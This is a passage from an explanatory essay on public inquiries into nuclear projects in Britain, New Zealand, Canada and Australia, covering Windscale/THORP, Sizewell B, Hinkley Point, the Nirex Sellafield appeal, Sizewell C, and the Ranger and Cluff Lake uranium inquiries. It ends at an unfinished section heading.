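On the inquiry's 92nd day, counsel for Friends of the Earth thanked the tribunal and accepted its complete integrity, but after the report came out, seventeen of the objectors' witnesses wrote to *The Times* that Parker had misunderstood, distorted or ignored their evidence. The most lasting criticism came from Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science who had represented the Network for Nuclear Concern at the inquiry. In *Rationality and Ritual* (1982), he argued that the inquiry had turned a political choice into a judicial finding of fact. The objectors disagreed with BNFL largely about whether to trust the nuclear institutions and what sort of society their plans would lead to. A judge weighing evidence on a single plant could only treat such concerns as factual mistakes or leave them out. In Wynne's account, the hearing worked as a ritual that made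 the outcome look as though it had been discovered through reasoning.

But parts of Parker's report show that he did not think he had settled everything. He refused to make his own energy forecast because it would be as uncertain as the rest, and he wrote that the power and the duty to decide belonged to the government. He also said he could not assess whether returning plutonium was riskier than refusing to reprocess.

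But in the same paragraph on plutonium he also said that permission would tend to slow the spread of weapons. On radiation, he asked whether the public would accept the risk, which is a question about what people value. He had compared the yearly danger from the works with travelling 250 miles by car, or with being a 60-year-old man for an hour and forty minutes, and he found it hard to believe that many people would be "so lacking in generosity" as to refuse it. For the workers he had a union official's evidence, but for the public he had only his own sense of what was reasonable. Wynne's description fits well here, because he presented that judgement in the report as a conclusion like the others.

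It also fits how Parker set the limits of the inquiry. Objectors saw THORP as a step towards an economy that ran on plutonium and needed heavier policing to protect it, and they asked for a separate inquiry into civil liberties before the plant went ahead. Parker replied that THORP did not commit the country to such an economy, and that a civil liberties inquiry would not be useful for about 15 years, if ever. He acknowledged that large projects gather momentum, but did not think this was a reason not to start one.

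Wynne was not neutral, since Parker had given no weight to his submission that only five years of monitoring could reassure Ravenglass. Greenhalgh, who was not neutral either, makes the best case for Parker's report. He argues that an inspector has to prefer one side's evidence to the other's, and that the report exists to explain that preference, not to summarise the debate. Parliament was responsible for the value judgements, and it made them. Just before the May vote, Tony Benn, the Energy Secretary, told MPs that they, not the judge or BNFL, were about to decide.

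That is formally right, but the second debate lasted three hours, and Shore told the House that he found the inspector's conclusions persuasive on the central issues, including the spread of nuclear weapons. MPs who wanted to treat these as open political questions had to argue against a judge's findings. That division of labour works only if the inspector keeps his own values out of his factual findings, which Parker did only some of the time.

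All three critics wanted to keep the inquiry procedure, including cross-examination. Wynne proposed appointing assessors with a wider range of views and allowing the report to reach no conclusion. David Pearce, an economist who led a study of the inquiry, suggested a panel drawn from the opposing camps. Greenhalgh objected that such a panel would never produce a clear recommendation.

### What became of the plant

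THORP opened in 1994, seven years after the earliest date BNFL had given the inquiry, and stopped reprocessing in November 2018. It cost about £1.8 billion, not counting associated plants. BNFL had given the inquiry a capital charge of £97,000 a tonne over 6,000 tonnes, which implies a cost of roughly £580 million in 1977 money. General inflation explains nearly all of the difference, so BNFL's estimate of the building cost was fairly good. The foreign customers it had promised also came.

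THORP reprocessed less fuel than BNFL had forecast. BNFL had told Parker that it would run the plant at half capacity, or 600 tonnes a year, for its first ten years. Over its whole life, THORP reprocessed about 9,300 tonnes, an average of about 390 a year. In 2005 its operators discovered that a broken pipe had leaked about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel into a sealed cell. The leak had gone unnoticed for about eight months, and the plant then stood idle for a long time.

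The economic assumptions proved the least accurate. Parker thought the price of uranium might well double by 2000, but at the end of that year it was about $7 a pound. The minimum programme he described for keeping the nuclear industry alive would have added eight power stations by 2000, but Britain completed three and built no commercial fast breeder. Two of Chapman's four conditions, on the uranium price and the early reuse of plutonium, were not met, and these had made up most of the case for THORP as a source of fuel. Parker also expected that Britain could shrink its plutonium stock by burning it in ordinary reactors. No British commercial power station did so, and the country now holds about 140 tonnes, part of it foreign-owned, which the government decided in 2025 to convert into a form suitable for burial.

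The two technologies he had weighed so differently both eventually worked. Windscale, by then renamed Sellafield, began turning liquid waste into glass around 1990, though with a French process instead of the one BNFL had described to the inquiry. The AGR fuel that THORP did not reprocess is now stored in ponds, with alkali added to the water to prevent the corrosion that had worried him. The plan is to bury it as it is.

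## What did the Sizewell B inquiry achieve, and what replaced it?

The Sizewell B inquiry, the next British inquiry of comparable weight, sat for more than three times as many days as Parker's. The Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the state company that generated power for England and Wales, applied in January 1981, under the Electric Lighting Act 1909, to build a pressurised water reactor (PWR) at Sizewell in Suffolk (Layfield, 1987, *Sizewell B public inquiry*). In a PWR, water at very high pressure carries heat out of the core. Most of the world's power reactors were of this type, but Britain had never built one to supply electricity. The inspector was Sir Frank Layfield, a planning barrister, assisted by four expert assessors.

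Layfield opened the hearings on 11 January 1983 and closed them on 7 March 1985, after 340 sitting days, mostly at Snape Maltings, according to The National Archives' *Sizewell B Inquiry*. He received some 5,000 documents, according to Hansard (1986). The economist John Kay (2001) counted 195 witnesses and more than 4,000 letters of objection. By March 1986 the inquiry had cost about £3.2 million to run, of which the CEGB had agreed to pay £2.3 million, according to Hansard. This excludes what the parties spent on their own cases.

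Layfield also asked for a counsel to the inquiry, which Parker had not had. A week after the opening, the Energy Secretary, Nigel Lawson, told MPs that Henry Brooke QC would take the role. Layfield had advised that he and the assessors needed this help to run the inquiry efficiently (Hansard, 1983). Brooke represented neither side, so he could press witnesses on points that no objector had the money or the expert to pursue. This partly made up for the government's refusal to fund the objectors, though Brooke could not call their witnesses for them.

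### Could the pressure vessel burst?

A PWR's core sits in a steel vessel some 20 centimetres thick, which holds water at about 155 times atmospheric pressure. A reactor has spare pumps and valves, but only one vessel. If the vessel burst, the emergency cooling could not keep the core covered, and flying steel might break the containment building. The CEGB therefore had to show that the vessel would not burst.

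Sir Alan Cottrell, a metallurgist who had studied how neutrons make steel brittle, raised doubts about this in evidence to a Commons select committee in 1974. He had been the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, and his evidence "caused quite a stir", according to the University of Cambridge's obituary. He feared that a crack too small for inspectors to find might grow as the reactor heated and cooled over the years, then suddenly run through the wall.

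Whether a crack in the vessel wall spreads suddenly depends on the stress in the wall, the depth of the crack and the toughness of the steel. For a shallow surface crack, engineers estimate the load on its tip as roughly K = 1.12 σ √(πa), where σ is the stress and a is the depth. The crack spreads suddenly when K reaches the steel's toughness. At a stress of 200 megapascals, in hot steel with a toughness of 200 (in megapascals times the square root of a metre), the critical depth is about 25 centimetres. That is more than the thickness of the wall, so a slowly growing crack would come through and leak before the vessel broke. If a pipe failed and emergency cooling water struck the inside of the wall, the cold surface would pull against the hotter steel behind it. This might raise the stress to 300, and the chilled, irradiated steel might have a toughness of only 60. The critical depth would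 then be about one centimetre. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why Cottrell worried about cracks that inspectors could miss.

Walter Marshall, a physicist at the Atomic Energy Authority and Britain's leading advocate of the PWR, set up a study group to answer him. Its first report, in 1976, combined fracture calculations with estimates of how many cracks a new vessel would contain and how many of them inspectors would find. The group assumed that crack depths followed an exponential distribution with a mean of about 6 millimetres, so roughly one crack in 55 would be deeper than 25 millimetres. It put the chance that an ultrasonic inspection would miss a crack x millimetres deep at 0.005 + 0.995e^(−0.113x), which is about 6 per cent for a 25-millimetre crack. To allow for simple mistakes by the inspector, the formula never gives a chance below half a per cent, however deep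 the crack.

Those numbers were expert judgement, because too few vessels had failed to provide statistics. They also looked optimistic for a time. When laboratories in several countries tested ultrasonic inspection on thick steel plates with deliberate flaws, the teams that followed the standard code procedure missed many of the large ones, though other ultrasonic methods did much better. Marshall's group reported again in 1982 and made its confidence in the vessel depend on good steel, careful manufacture and more capable inspection. By the time Layfield opened the inquiry, Marshall was chairman of the CEGB, so the main answer to Cottrell came from a group led by the man who now ran the applicant. That makes Cottrell's own change of mind more important. According to the *Sir Alan Cottrell Tribute* (2012), the committee's report persuaded him that the CEGB could make a robust enough safety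 case.

The case had two parts, which ONR's *Integrity of metal structures, systems and components* (2024) still describes as a precedent. First the CEGB had to show that the vessel was well made, by following an established design code and adding extra measures on materials, quality control and inspection. Then it had to show that the vessel could tolerate any crack that inspectors might have missed, and that the inspections worked. ONR now looks for a margin of two, which means that at the end of the plant's life the steel should tolerate a crack at least twice the size of one that inspectors can detect, after allowing for growth. If the steel could tolerate a 30-millimetre crack, inspectors would need to be able to find any crack that would grow to more than 15 millimetres by the end of the plant's life.

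For the most critical parts of Sizewell B, a separate body checked the inspection teams' methods and competence. ONR traces today's European method for qualifying inspections, which includes blind trials on specimens, to that work. The inquiry was only partly responsible, since Cottrell had started the argument inside government nine years earlier and most of the technical answer was ready before the inquiry opened. But the CEGB had to defend that answer in public, and in 1991 an energy minister still cited Layfield's report when an MP asked whether the vessel might burst (Hansard, 1991).

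### Would the station pay?

The CEGB argued that Sizewell B would save enough on fuel to repay its construction cost, even without a shortage of power stations. It expected the reactor to run almost constantly on cheap fuel, so that older coal and oil stations could burn less. The argument depended on the price of coal decades ahead, the construction cost and how reliably the reactor would run. The CEGB entered its assumptions about all three into a model of the entire generating system.

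Layfield found that the CEGB had "significantly over-estimated" future prices for heavy fuel oil and coal, but work by his consultants, the Cambridge Energy Research Group, helped convince him that nuclear power would still be cheaper. Much of this account comes from Stanley Orme, Labour's energy spokesman, who attacked the report in the Commons on 23 February 1987 (Hansard, 1987). Orme said that productivity in the coal industry had risen by 23 per cent since the hearings, that oil and coal prices had changed dramatically, and that the CEGB's own estimate of the building cost had risen by 11 per cent, to £1,550 million. The Cambridge consultants had meanwhile redone their calculations, and now thought that the uncertainty was great and that nuclear power was unlikely to offer substantial economic benefits under a broad range of assumptions.

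Kay goes further, arguing that Sizewell B would not have made sense even if wholesale electricity prices had been twice as high, and that nobody at Snape came close to finding this out. He quotes a CEGB witness who distinguished "open expertise" from "closed expertise", which covered matters on which only the CEGB was competent to speak. He argues that the objectors had nothing useful to say about the business case and disliked the consultants' intervention. The government's plan to sell the electricity industry exposed the true costs, because ministers, advisers and company directors would be personally liable for what they told investors. In 1989 the government withdrew the nuclear stations from the sale and halted further PWRs.

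Kay is a little unfair to Layfield, who did catch the inflated fuel prices and pay for independent analysis. Timing also explains some of the failure, since much of the fall in fuel prices came after the last hearing day and ministers decided on evidence that was two years old. Kay answers the objection about hindsight by arguing that people could have envisaged every one of these changes in 1987. He proposes an inquiry with the power and resources to investigate for itself. Layfield's counsel and consultants did some of this, but they still worked mostly on a model that the applicant had built.

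### Judging a design that the regulator was still reviewing

Layfield's terms of reference required him to consider the station's safety, and in particular the views of the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the licensing authority. The Commons energy committee had recommended that the inspectorate settle the site licence before the inquiry, and the government had accepted this, according to Orme. But in February 1987, almost two years after the last hearing, the station still had no licence. The chief inspector, Eddie Ryder, had told the committee a month earlier that he was short of staff. He chose to delay work on new projects rather than lower his standards.

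The objectors had documents to work with, since ministers had promised the inquiry the CEGB's pre-construction safety report and reference design, as well as the second Marshall report (Hansard, 1982). But the design and the safety report kept changing, and no objector ever cross-examined anyone on the version for which the inspectorate finally granted the licence. The CEGB promised to publish that version only after the inquiry, the debate and the decision, and it withheld commercially sensitive parts (Hansard, 1987).

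Layfield therefore had to predict that the regulator would refuse a licence unless the remaining problems were solved, because it had not yet found the plant safe. Holding the hearing early has some merit, since a good objection can still change an unfinished design. But objectors at Sizewell had to criticise a design that was still changing, and the CEGB could answer that a competent inspectorate would deal with any remaining problems.

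### A published limit on risk

Layfield delivered most of his report in December 1986 and the rest the following month, recommending consent. He had good confidence that the station would be safe enough to be tolerable, provided the expected economic benefit justified the risk. Parker had treated safety and cost as separate questions, but on Layfield's reasoning an uneconomic plant could not be tolerable. If Kay is right about the economics, his argument also weakens the safety finding.

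The report ran to more than 3,000 pages and did not deal with the Chernobyl accident, which happened in April 1986 while Layfield was writing. In the debate, Orme asked why the government had not reopened the inquiry. The Energy Secretary, Peter Walker, was there only to listen, since he still had to decide. He approved the station on 12 March 1987. According to the East Anglian Film Archive's *The CEGB Are Full Of Praise For The Decision To Go Ahead*, the CEGB's managing director, John Baker, answered a television reporter's question about Chernobyl by pointing out that the Russians themselves had blamed design failures. That answer dealt with the reactor's design more than with the risk of operator error. Layfield had written that human error could have a large effect on safety and that nobody yet had a reliable way to measure it. He wanted operators to have had a simulator to train on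 for a year before any fuel was loaded into the reactor.

Layfield made thirteen recommendations. By the end of 1987 the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate had turned two of them into conditions of the site licence, and the CEGB had invited parish councils near its nuclear stations to send members to new liaison councils. Layfield also recommended that the two bodies remove avoidable differences between the inspectorate's safety principles and the CEGB's design criteria, and explain the rest. The inspectorate issued an amendment to its *Safety Assessment principles for Nuclear Power Reactors* (1982) in December 1988 and began a wider review.

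His most lasting request was for an official statement of how much nuclear risk people should have to put up with. He thought the public could not see the basis on which the state regulated nuclear safety, and he wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), to which the inspectorate belonged, responded in February 1988 with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, which it revised in 1992. The document distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it in return for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and expect further reductions where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it as it is.

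HSE then put figures on the boundaries, which in the 1992 revision stood as follows:

| Annual risk of death | What HSE used it for | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any substantial group of workers should run | About the highest risk that large groups, such as miners at the coalface, ordinarily accepted |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should run from one large industrial plant | Ten times stricter than for workers, and about the average risk of dying in traffic |
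| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for a new nuclear station | The Hinkley Point inquiry |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable | About the risk of electrocution at home |

The operator must reduce any risk between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level until further reduction is not reasonably practicable. HSE wrote that below one in a million, it would not be reasonable to consider improvements that cost money, so long as precautions were maintained.

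An accident that killed hundreds of people was harder to judge. HSE compared it with other disasters that Britain guarded against. The calculated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties at the refineries and chemical works on Canvey Island in the Thames was one in 5,000 a year, after safety improvements. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the chance of a freak tide overtopping it below one in 1,000 a year. In 1988 HSE concluded that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, from an entire programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. Four years later it stopped trying to set a limit for a whole programme and considered only single plants, because nobody knew how risky future designs would be.

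Some of this reasoning is weak. The risk that miners run shows what people will do for a living when they have few other jobs to choose from, which doesn't mean they think it fair. The public also did little to set the limits. HSE invited comments and received them from 24 organisations and individuals (Hansard, 1988). But the limits gave British objectors a published figure to hold the regulator to, which they had lacked before 1988. HSE also conceded that the final judgement belonged to the people who bear the risk, and it later extended the method from nuclear stations to its decisions about workplace risks in general.

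### Hinkley Point and the figure that changed

The CEGB next applied to build a copy of Sizewell B at Hinkley Point in Somerset. Michael Barnes QC, who held the inquiry in 1988 and 1989, largely accepted the new risk guidance as a clear and accurate account, but he proposed a stricter limit on risk to the public of one in 100,000 a year. HSE kept its general limit, replying that Barnes had been judging one proposal, not every factory in Britain. But it adopted his figure for new nuclear stations because it thought the figure was broadly achievable and measurable. It did not adopt his proposed limit of one in 5,000 for the average worker on the site. An operator could meet such a limit on paper by counting more office staff and temporary contractors in the average.

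Barnes recommended approving the original Hinkley Point C and the government gave consent in 1990, but it had already stopped new PWRs and the station was never built. Sizewell B came into service in 1995. Britain approved its next nuclear station 21 years later, a different Hinkley Point C with French reactors (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Delivering nuclear power*, 2023).

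### How objectors won at Sellafield

Nirex, which the nuclear industry had set up to dispose of its waste, had been investigating rock near Sellafield since 1989 as a possible site for a deep repository. In 1994 it applied to sink shafts and build an underground laboratory called the Rock Characterisation Facility. Cumbria County Council, whose consultants thought the site was poor, refused permission in December. Nirex appealed, and an inspector, Chris McDonald, held an inquiry from September 1995 to February 1996.

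Nirex's barristers tried to keep the repository out of the inquiry. Read, Barratt and colleagues (1996), in *Closing Submissions of the Appellant*, argued that the laboratory did not commit anyone to a repository. The laboratory would cost £195 million, while a repository would cost £1,820 million, of which Nirex had already spent £391 million. They acknowledged that Nirex had no safety case, and said it could gather the evidence only underground. They argued that the minister should therefore ask only whether the regulator would be bound to refuse a repository there. That test would make most of what the objectors had said irrelevant, though it had taken up about half of the inquiry's time. The barristers also pointed out that the council's consultants had based their low opinion of the site on calculations that their own report warned readers not to rely on.

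Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth presented their own safety evidence, and independent academic geologists also criticised the proposal. The volcanic rock under Sellafield was heavily fractured and had a complicated structure. Water moving through it might carry radioactive material up towards the surface, and Nirex could not yet model that flow well enough to show that a repository would meet the government's risk target of one in a million a year. Objectors also questioned how Nirex had chosen the site. Much of the waste was already at Sellafield and the local economy depended on the works. Those were good reasons for a company to want the site, but they were not evidence that the rock was suitable.

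McDonald recommended refusal and advised Nirex to look at more promising sites elsewhere. John Gummer, the Environment Secretary, dismissed the appeal on 17 March 1997. His reasons were the gaps in the science, the way Nirex had chosen the site, and the harm to the landscape.

Objectors won here, after losing at Windscale and Sizewell, partly because the local authority was on their side. It had refused permission and could pay for lawyers and consultants. The decision was also not urgent, because the waste could stay in surface stores and no power station depended on the result. Missing safety evidence, which had not prevented approval at Sizewell, counted against Nirex. Layfield could leave open questions about the reactor to the inspectorate, which could demand fewer welds or better inspection, but no condition attached to a permission can improve a site's geology. Nirex argued that it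 needed the laboratory to find out whether the site was good. That argument, which can be made for any experiment, had some force, but much less once the inspector thought that better sites probably existed. Britain still has no site for a deep repository.

### Need becomes a matter of policy

Long inquiries became a political grievance, especially after the one into Heathrow's Terminal 5 lasted even longer than Sizewell B's. The Planning Act 2008 replaced them for large infrastructure projects in England and Wales. After public consultation and scrutiny in Parliament, ministers now issue national policy statements that set out what kinds of infrastructure the country needs. A company applies for a development consent order, and inspectors have up to six months to examine the application and three more to report. The minister then has another three months to decide.

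Under the Act, the examiners and the minister may disregard an objection that is really about the merits of a policy statement. The residents in the earlier example, who wanted to argue that a new reactor was not needed, would therefore have to do so in the consultation on the statement, years before the examination, or challenge the statement in court within six weeks of its publication. The nuclear statement of 2011 declared a need for new stations and named eight sites, including Sizewell and Hinkley Point. Anyone can still take part in an examination by registering and sending a summary of their views. But the examiners work mainly from written submissions and ask most of the questions at hearings themselves. They allow cross-examination by others only if they think it necessary to test the evidence properly or to give someone a fair chance to put a case.

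The need for new nuclear stations can still be challenged when government policy decides it. In February 2007, before the Act, Greenpeace persuaded the High Court that the government had consulted unfairly on whether to support new stations. The government consulted again and reached the same conclusion in January 2008. Greenpeace had won on procedure, and no forecasters were cross-examined.

Sizewell C, a pair of French-designed reactors beside the older stations, shows how the system works. The examination had to finish by 14 October 2021, and the inspectors spent two weeks of July on hearings about particular issues, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *Sizewell C issue specific hearing sessions commence* (2021), published just before the first hearing. The station would need a permanent mains water supply in one of the driest parts of England, and late in the process the inspectors learned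 that the local water company could not promise one. The developer proposed a temporary desalination plant for the early years of construction. In February 2022 the inspectors advised that the case for consent would not be made until the developer resolved the question of a permanent supply and showed how it would affect protected wildlife sites.

Kwasi Kwarteng, the Business Secretary, gave consent in July 2022 all the same. He was satisfied that a water supply would probably be found, and he treated the water company's future works as a separate project that would have its own environmental assessment. Local campaigners argued in court that a power station without water is not a complete project, so the effects of supplying it had to be assessed first. The High Court rejected this argument in June 2023, as did the Court of Appeal that December. The judges had only to find that the law left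 the judgement to Kwarteng, whether or not they agreed with him. ONR granted the site licence in May 2024, so consent came before the regulator's licence, as it had at Sizewell B.

The new procedure is faster. Sizewell B took more than six years from application to consent, and Layfield spent more than two of those years hearing evidence and nearly two writing his report. Sizewell C took about 26 months. But the government and its investors did not commit the money until July 2025, three years after consent, so the examination accounts for only a small part of the wait. Nobody at the examination tested the economics as Layfield had tried to. His consultants had the CEGB's assumptions to work on. *Sizewell C the Unanswered Questions* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Sizewell C, complains that the government has published only a summary of the business case despite repeated requests, although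 a National Audit Office report has since released some of the figures.

In 2025 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, described Britain as the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. It mostly criticised overlapping regulators, environmental rules and excessive caution, not public hearings. The panel wanted a single commission to take the final regulatory decisions, and argued that companies and inspectors kept spending on risks that were already very small. Its position on small risks was close to what HSE had written in 1992, that a company need not pay for further improvements when a risk is below one in a million a year. Ministers accepted the recommendations in principle and published a full response in 2026.

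## What did commissions in Australia, Canada and New Zealand do?

In the 1970s, governments in Australia, Canada and New Zealand put the question of need to commissions of inquiry, long before Britain moved it into national policy statements. The government appoints the commissioners and sets their terms of reference. The commissioners take evidence in public and write a report. They cannot license anything, and the government need not follow their advice, but they can consider whether a country wants a technology at all, which an American licensing board cannot do.

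### New Zealand's reactors

New Zealand had no nuclear plants and got about 80 per cent of its electricity from hydropower. Its official planners first proposed nuclear stations in 1968, and in 1976 they wanted a decision in principle within about a year. The National Party had promised at the 1975 election to hold a public inquiry before any decision. In September 1976, now in government, it appointed a royal commission of five under Sir Thaddeus McCarthy, a former president of the Court of Appeal. Two months later Parliament received a petition with 333,088 signatures calling for a non-nuclear future.

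The commission's warrant, which defined its task, asked for a report on "the likely consequences of a nuclear power programme". McCarthy told the opening session that this did not permit the commission to say whether New Zealand should have nuclear power. But ministers had encouraged a broad reading, and the commissioners came to think that nobody could judge the consequences of nuclear power without comparing it with the alternatives. They eventually treated the need for nuclear power as a primary issue.

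The Royal Commission on Nuclear Power Generation in New Zealand (1978) sat for 52 days and received 141 submissions. Any participant could cross-examine without a lawyer, and the commissioners never refused permission. They circulated submissions in advance so that people could prepare questions. Before travelling abroad, they asked the main participants whom they should see, and interviewed three-quarters of the 28 people and organisations that opponents of nuclear power had suggested. The Treasury thought no decision would be needed for 20 years and gave evidence only when the commission insisted.

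Much of the argument was about forecasts of electricity demand. In 1976 an official committee had predicted that demand could reach 49,774 gigawatt-hours in 1990 and as much as 80,400 by the end of the century. Objectors attacked such figures as extravagant, and officials had to defend them under cross-examination. In May 1977, during the hearings, a majority of the committee lowered its forecast to 47,664 gigawatt-hours for 1991–92, and a minority lowered it to 41,747. The electricity department cut its estimate for the end of the century to between 60,000 and 70,000. The planners then dropped nuclear power from the options they might need in the next 15 years.

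The commissioners claimed that their inquiry had probably done as much as anything to change these views. They had an interest in thinking so, and they acknowledged that growth in demand had been slowing for four years and that two other studies had influenced the departments. It is hard to separate the effects of the questioning and the slowdown, but the officials did have to reconsider their figures in public while they could still change the plan.

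By late 1977 some people were asking whether the commission still needed to report. It continued, partly to check whether the new forecasts were sounder than the old ones. In April 1978 it found no case for an early commitment to nuclear power, though it wanted the country to keep the option open. New Zealand has never built a nuclear power station. In 2000 it generated less than 40,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity, under half the highest forecast from 1976.

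### Ontario pays its critics

Ontario Hydro, the province's publicly owned electricity company, announced in February 1974 that it would double its generating capacity in ten years. Stephen Lewis, leader of the New Democratic Party, said the province could not afford the projected cost of $24 billion. In March 1975, with an election due that September, the premier, Bill Davis, ordered a royal commission (Conway 2014, *Ontario's Electrical Future*). Arthur Porter, an engineering professor, chaired it, and the other members were a paper-company executive, a journalist, a farmer and an economist.

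The commission had to examine Hydro's planning for 1983 to 1993 and relate it to the environment, the economy and the use of energy. It held preliminary meetings around the province, where people could speak for a few minutes each. At Thunder Bay on 9 December 1975 it had 23 submissions to hear, the most in any of the 14 cities it had visited, and its chair, an economist, allowed about ten minutes for each. In December 1977 the government also asked the commission to look more closely at nuclear power.

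A planner from the city, Mr Fielders, complained there that Hydro consulted local people only after it had settled its goals. He wanted money for interested groups to commission their own studies and interpret Hydro's technical reports. George McCague, the farmer on the commission, replied that the commission was already willing to pay for research and for preparing briefs. He called this "an experiment", according to the transcript of the Royal Commission on Electric Power Planning (1975). Fielders said the province should make the funding permanent and available for challenging every project Hydro proposed.

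The commission paid out $357,315.84 in all, about $15 for every million dollars Hydro planned to spend. Energy Probe, an environmental group in Toronto, received about $50,000, the Sierra Club of Ontario $35,000 and the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility (CCNR) $25,000. The largest grant Conway lists, $67,500, went to the Public Interest Coalition for Energy Planning, an office the commission had organised to encourage participation. The rest went to other groups, individuals and consultants.

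The money let the groups do more than criticise. William Stevenson, the economist on the commission, had told Energy Probe that it might do some of the work better than the commission's own small research staff. Hydro had estimated future demand mainly by extending past trends and tying electricity use to economic growth. Energy Probe and others instead described a possible future, such as one in which each person used no more energy than people did then, and asked what insulation, appliances and prices would be needed to reach it. The commission adopted a version of this method and recommended it to Hydro. It also concluded that zero growth in energy use per person by 2000 was a realistic goal.

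Its final report, in February 1980, recommended planning for electricity demand to grow by 2.5 to 4 per cent a year. Hydro had earlier assumed 7 per cent. Over 20 years, demand nearly quadruples at 7 per cent, slightly more than doubles at 4 per cent, and grows by just under two-thirds at 2.5 per cent. The commission did not reject nuclear power. *Royal Commission questions Ontario Hydro growth assumptions*, a summary in a trade journal, reports that Porter expected Ontario to need three nuclear stations by the end of the century beyond those already running or under construction.

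CCNR pursued reactor safety separately. It received leaked internal documents on the subject in May 1978 and wrote to Porter in June. According to CCNR, a committee of the provincial legislature held extensive public hearings on the safety of Ontario's reactors only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

The government accepted 82 of Porter's 88 recommendations. It rejected his proposal for a permanent Ontario Energy Commission to advise the government and the public on energy policy, saying the Ministry of Energy could do this. It put off a decision on regular funding for public groups, though it would pay for expert witnesses at some environmental hearings. At the 1981 election the governing party campaigned on faster construction of the Darlington nuclear station. Most historians have judged the commission interesting but ineffective, because it was a weaker economy that eventually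 slowed Hydro's expansion. Conway thinks they underrate what the commission did for energy research outside Hydro. Both views may be right. By 1980 Ontario had groups that could produce a rival energy plan, but no official body had to consider one.

### Ranger: a mine, a park and a land claim

Australia's inquiry examined a single proposed uranium mine, at Ranger, east of Darwin in the Northern Territory. The government's Australian Atomic Energy Commission and a private company wanted to develop the deposits there. A 1974 law let ministers appoint a commission to examine a project's environmental effects. It defined the environment as "all aspects of the surroundings of man", including people's surroundings as members of social groups, so a mining town's effects on Aboriginal communities counted as environmental effects, just as water pollution did.

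Russell Fox, a senior judge, presided over the Ranger Uranium Environmental Inquiry. The other commissioners were Graeme Kelleher, a civil engineer, and Charles Kerr, a professor of preventive and social medicine (Parliament of Australia, *Ranger Uranium Environmental Inquiry, 1976-77*). They sat for 121 days between September 1975 and March 1977 and heard 303 witnesses (Ranger Uranium Environmental Inquiry, 1977, second report). Witnesses gave evidence in public and on oath, and could cross-examine one another with the commission's permission.

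Many objectors opposed the mine because they opposed nuclear power everywhere. The environmental impact statement had not covered that objection, but Fox agreed to hear them. His first report, in October 1976, found that the hazards of mining and of running reactors, if properly regulated, did not justify leaving the uranium in the ground. It found that nuclear waste and the risk of terrorism did not justify this on their own either, but that Australia should keep both under review. The commissioners worried most about the spread of nuclear weapons, and wrote that the nuclear industry was "unintentionally contributing to an increased risk of nuclear war".

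The Fox commissioners nevertheless advised against a permanent refusal to sell uranium, because it would probably not stop other countries building reactors and would breach Australia's duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They could not decide whether sales should start soon or wait several years. Waiting might give time for better safeguards, and a two-year delay would cost at most some tens of millions of dollars. Starting soon might give Australia more influence as a supplier. They left the choice to Parliament because it depended on diplomacy. Mining interests took the report as permission to go ahead, while *What the Fox Report Really Said*, an article in *Australian Left Review*, argued that the report had accepted the main thrust of the opponents' evidence.

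The second report, in May 1977, dealt with the region. During the inquiry, Parliament passed the Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976. Normally, a judge acting as Aboriginal Land Commissioner would hear a claim and advise the minister, who could then put the land in trust for its traditional owners. The Act gave a finding by Fox's commission the same effect as the judge's recommendation. The commissioners therefore delayed their report, held hearings on the claims in December and February, and found that Aboriginal groups were entitled by tradition to part of the area. Parliament had already been considering land rights for some time, but the inquiry gave these claimants a hearing sooner than they would otherwise have had one, and it settled title and mining together.

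The commissioners tried to separate conflicting land uses by proposing a mining area, Aboriginal land and a large national park, with a limit on the size of the mining town. They returned to the site at the request of the Northern Land Council, which represented the traditional owners, to examine how close the mine's southern boundary would come to sacred sites at Mount Brockman. The boundary they recommended differed from the council's. They also wanted continuing research and monitoring under a committee chaired by a supervising scientist, according to a summary by the National Archives of Australia quoted in Wikipedia's *Ranger Uranium Environmental Inquiry*.

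The traditional owners and the council opposed the mine. The commissioners did not dispute this or put it down to ignorance. They thought the few who had earlier seemed to approve had probably known less about the plans, and that Aboriginal people had a "justifiable complaint" about how far the plans had gone before they were properly heard. Despite the large royalties, the commissioners would not say that the mine would benefit the owners. They acknowledged that they were "a tribunal of white men" and that no compromise was possible, because they had to either treat the opposition as conclusive or set it aside. They concluded that the opposition "should not be allowed to prevail".

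That is candid but gives little reason for the choice. The commissioners saw their task as balancing the benefits to Australians against the damage. A body with that task will tend to treat a refusal as one more harm to reduce. The commissioners accordingly proposed limits on the newcomers, whom Aboriginal people feared most. If the owners had a right to refuse, no such limits could make up for overriding it. The Land Rights Act generally gave traditional owners a say over mining on their land, but Parliament exempted Ranger.

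In August 1977 Prime Minister Malcolm Fraser announced further uranium development under strict controls in *Uranium-Australia's Decision*. He said the government had accepted almost all of Fox's recommendations, according to The Sydney Morning Herald. The office of the Supervising Scientist dates from 1978 and Kakadu National Park from 1979, and both still exist. The mine, surrounded by the park, produced uranium from 1981 to 2021.

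### Cluff Lake

In 1977 Saskatchewan asked the Cluff Lake Board of Inquiry, led by Justice Edward Bayda, to assess a mine planned by the company Amok and to consider whether the uranium industry should expand at all. According to R. G. Barsi, a provincial pollution official, the board was told to review all available information and receive public comment. It held overview hearings on the broader questions, and the federal Environmental Protection Service (1978) prepared an 18-page brief for them.

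The board reported in May 1978 in favour of the mine and of expansion, with conditions. An article of the time, *Three nuclear inquiries conclude in Canada*, described its report as "hostile to environmentalists". In April 1979 the health minister was asked in the Legislative Assembly of Saskatchewan (1979) about criticism from a doctor, John Bury. He used the report as his defence, saying the government was following its recommendations very carefully. The mine opened in 1980 and closed in 2002. Its owner has since applied to hand long-term control of the site to the province, according to the CNSC, Canada's nuclear regulator.

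### Had the governments already chosen?

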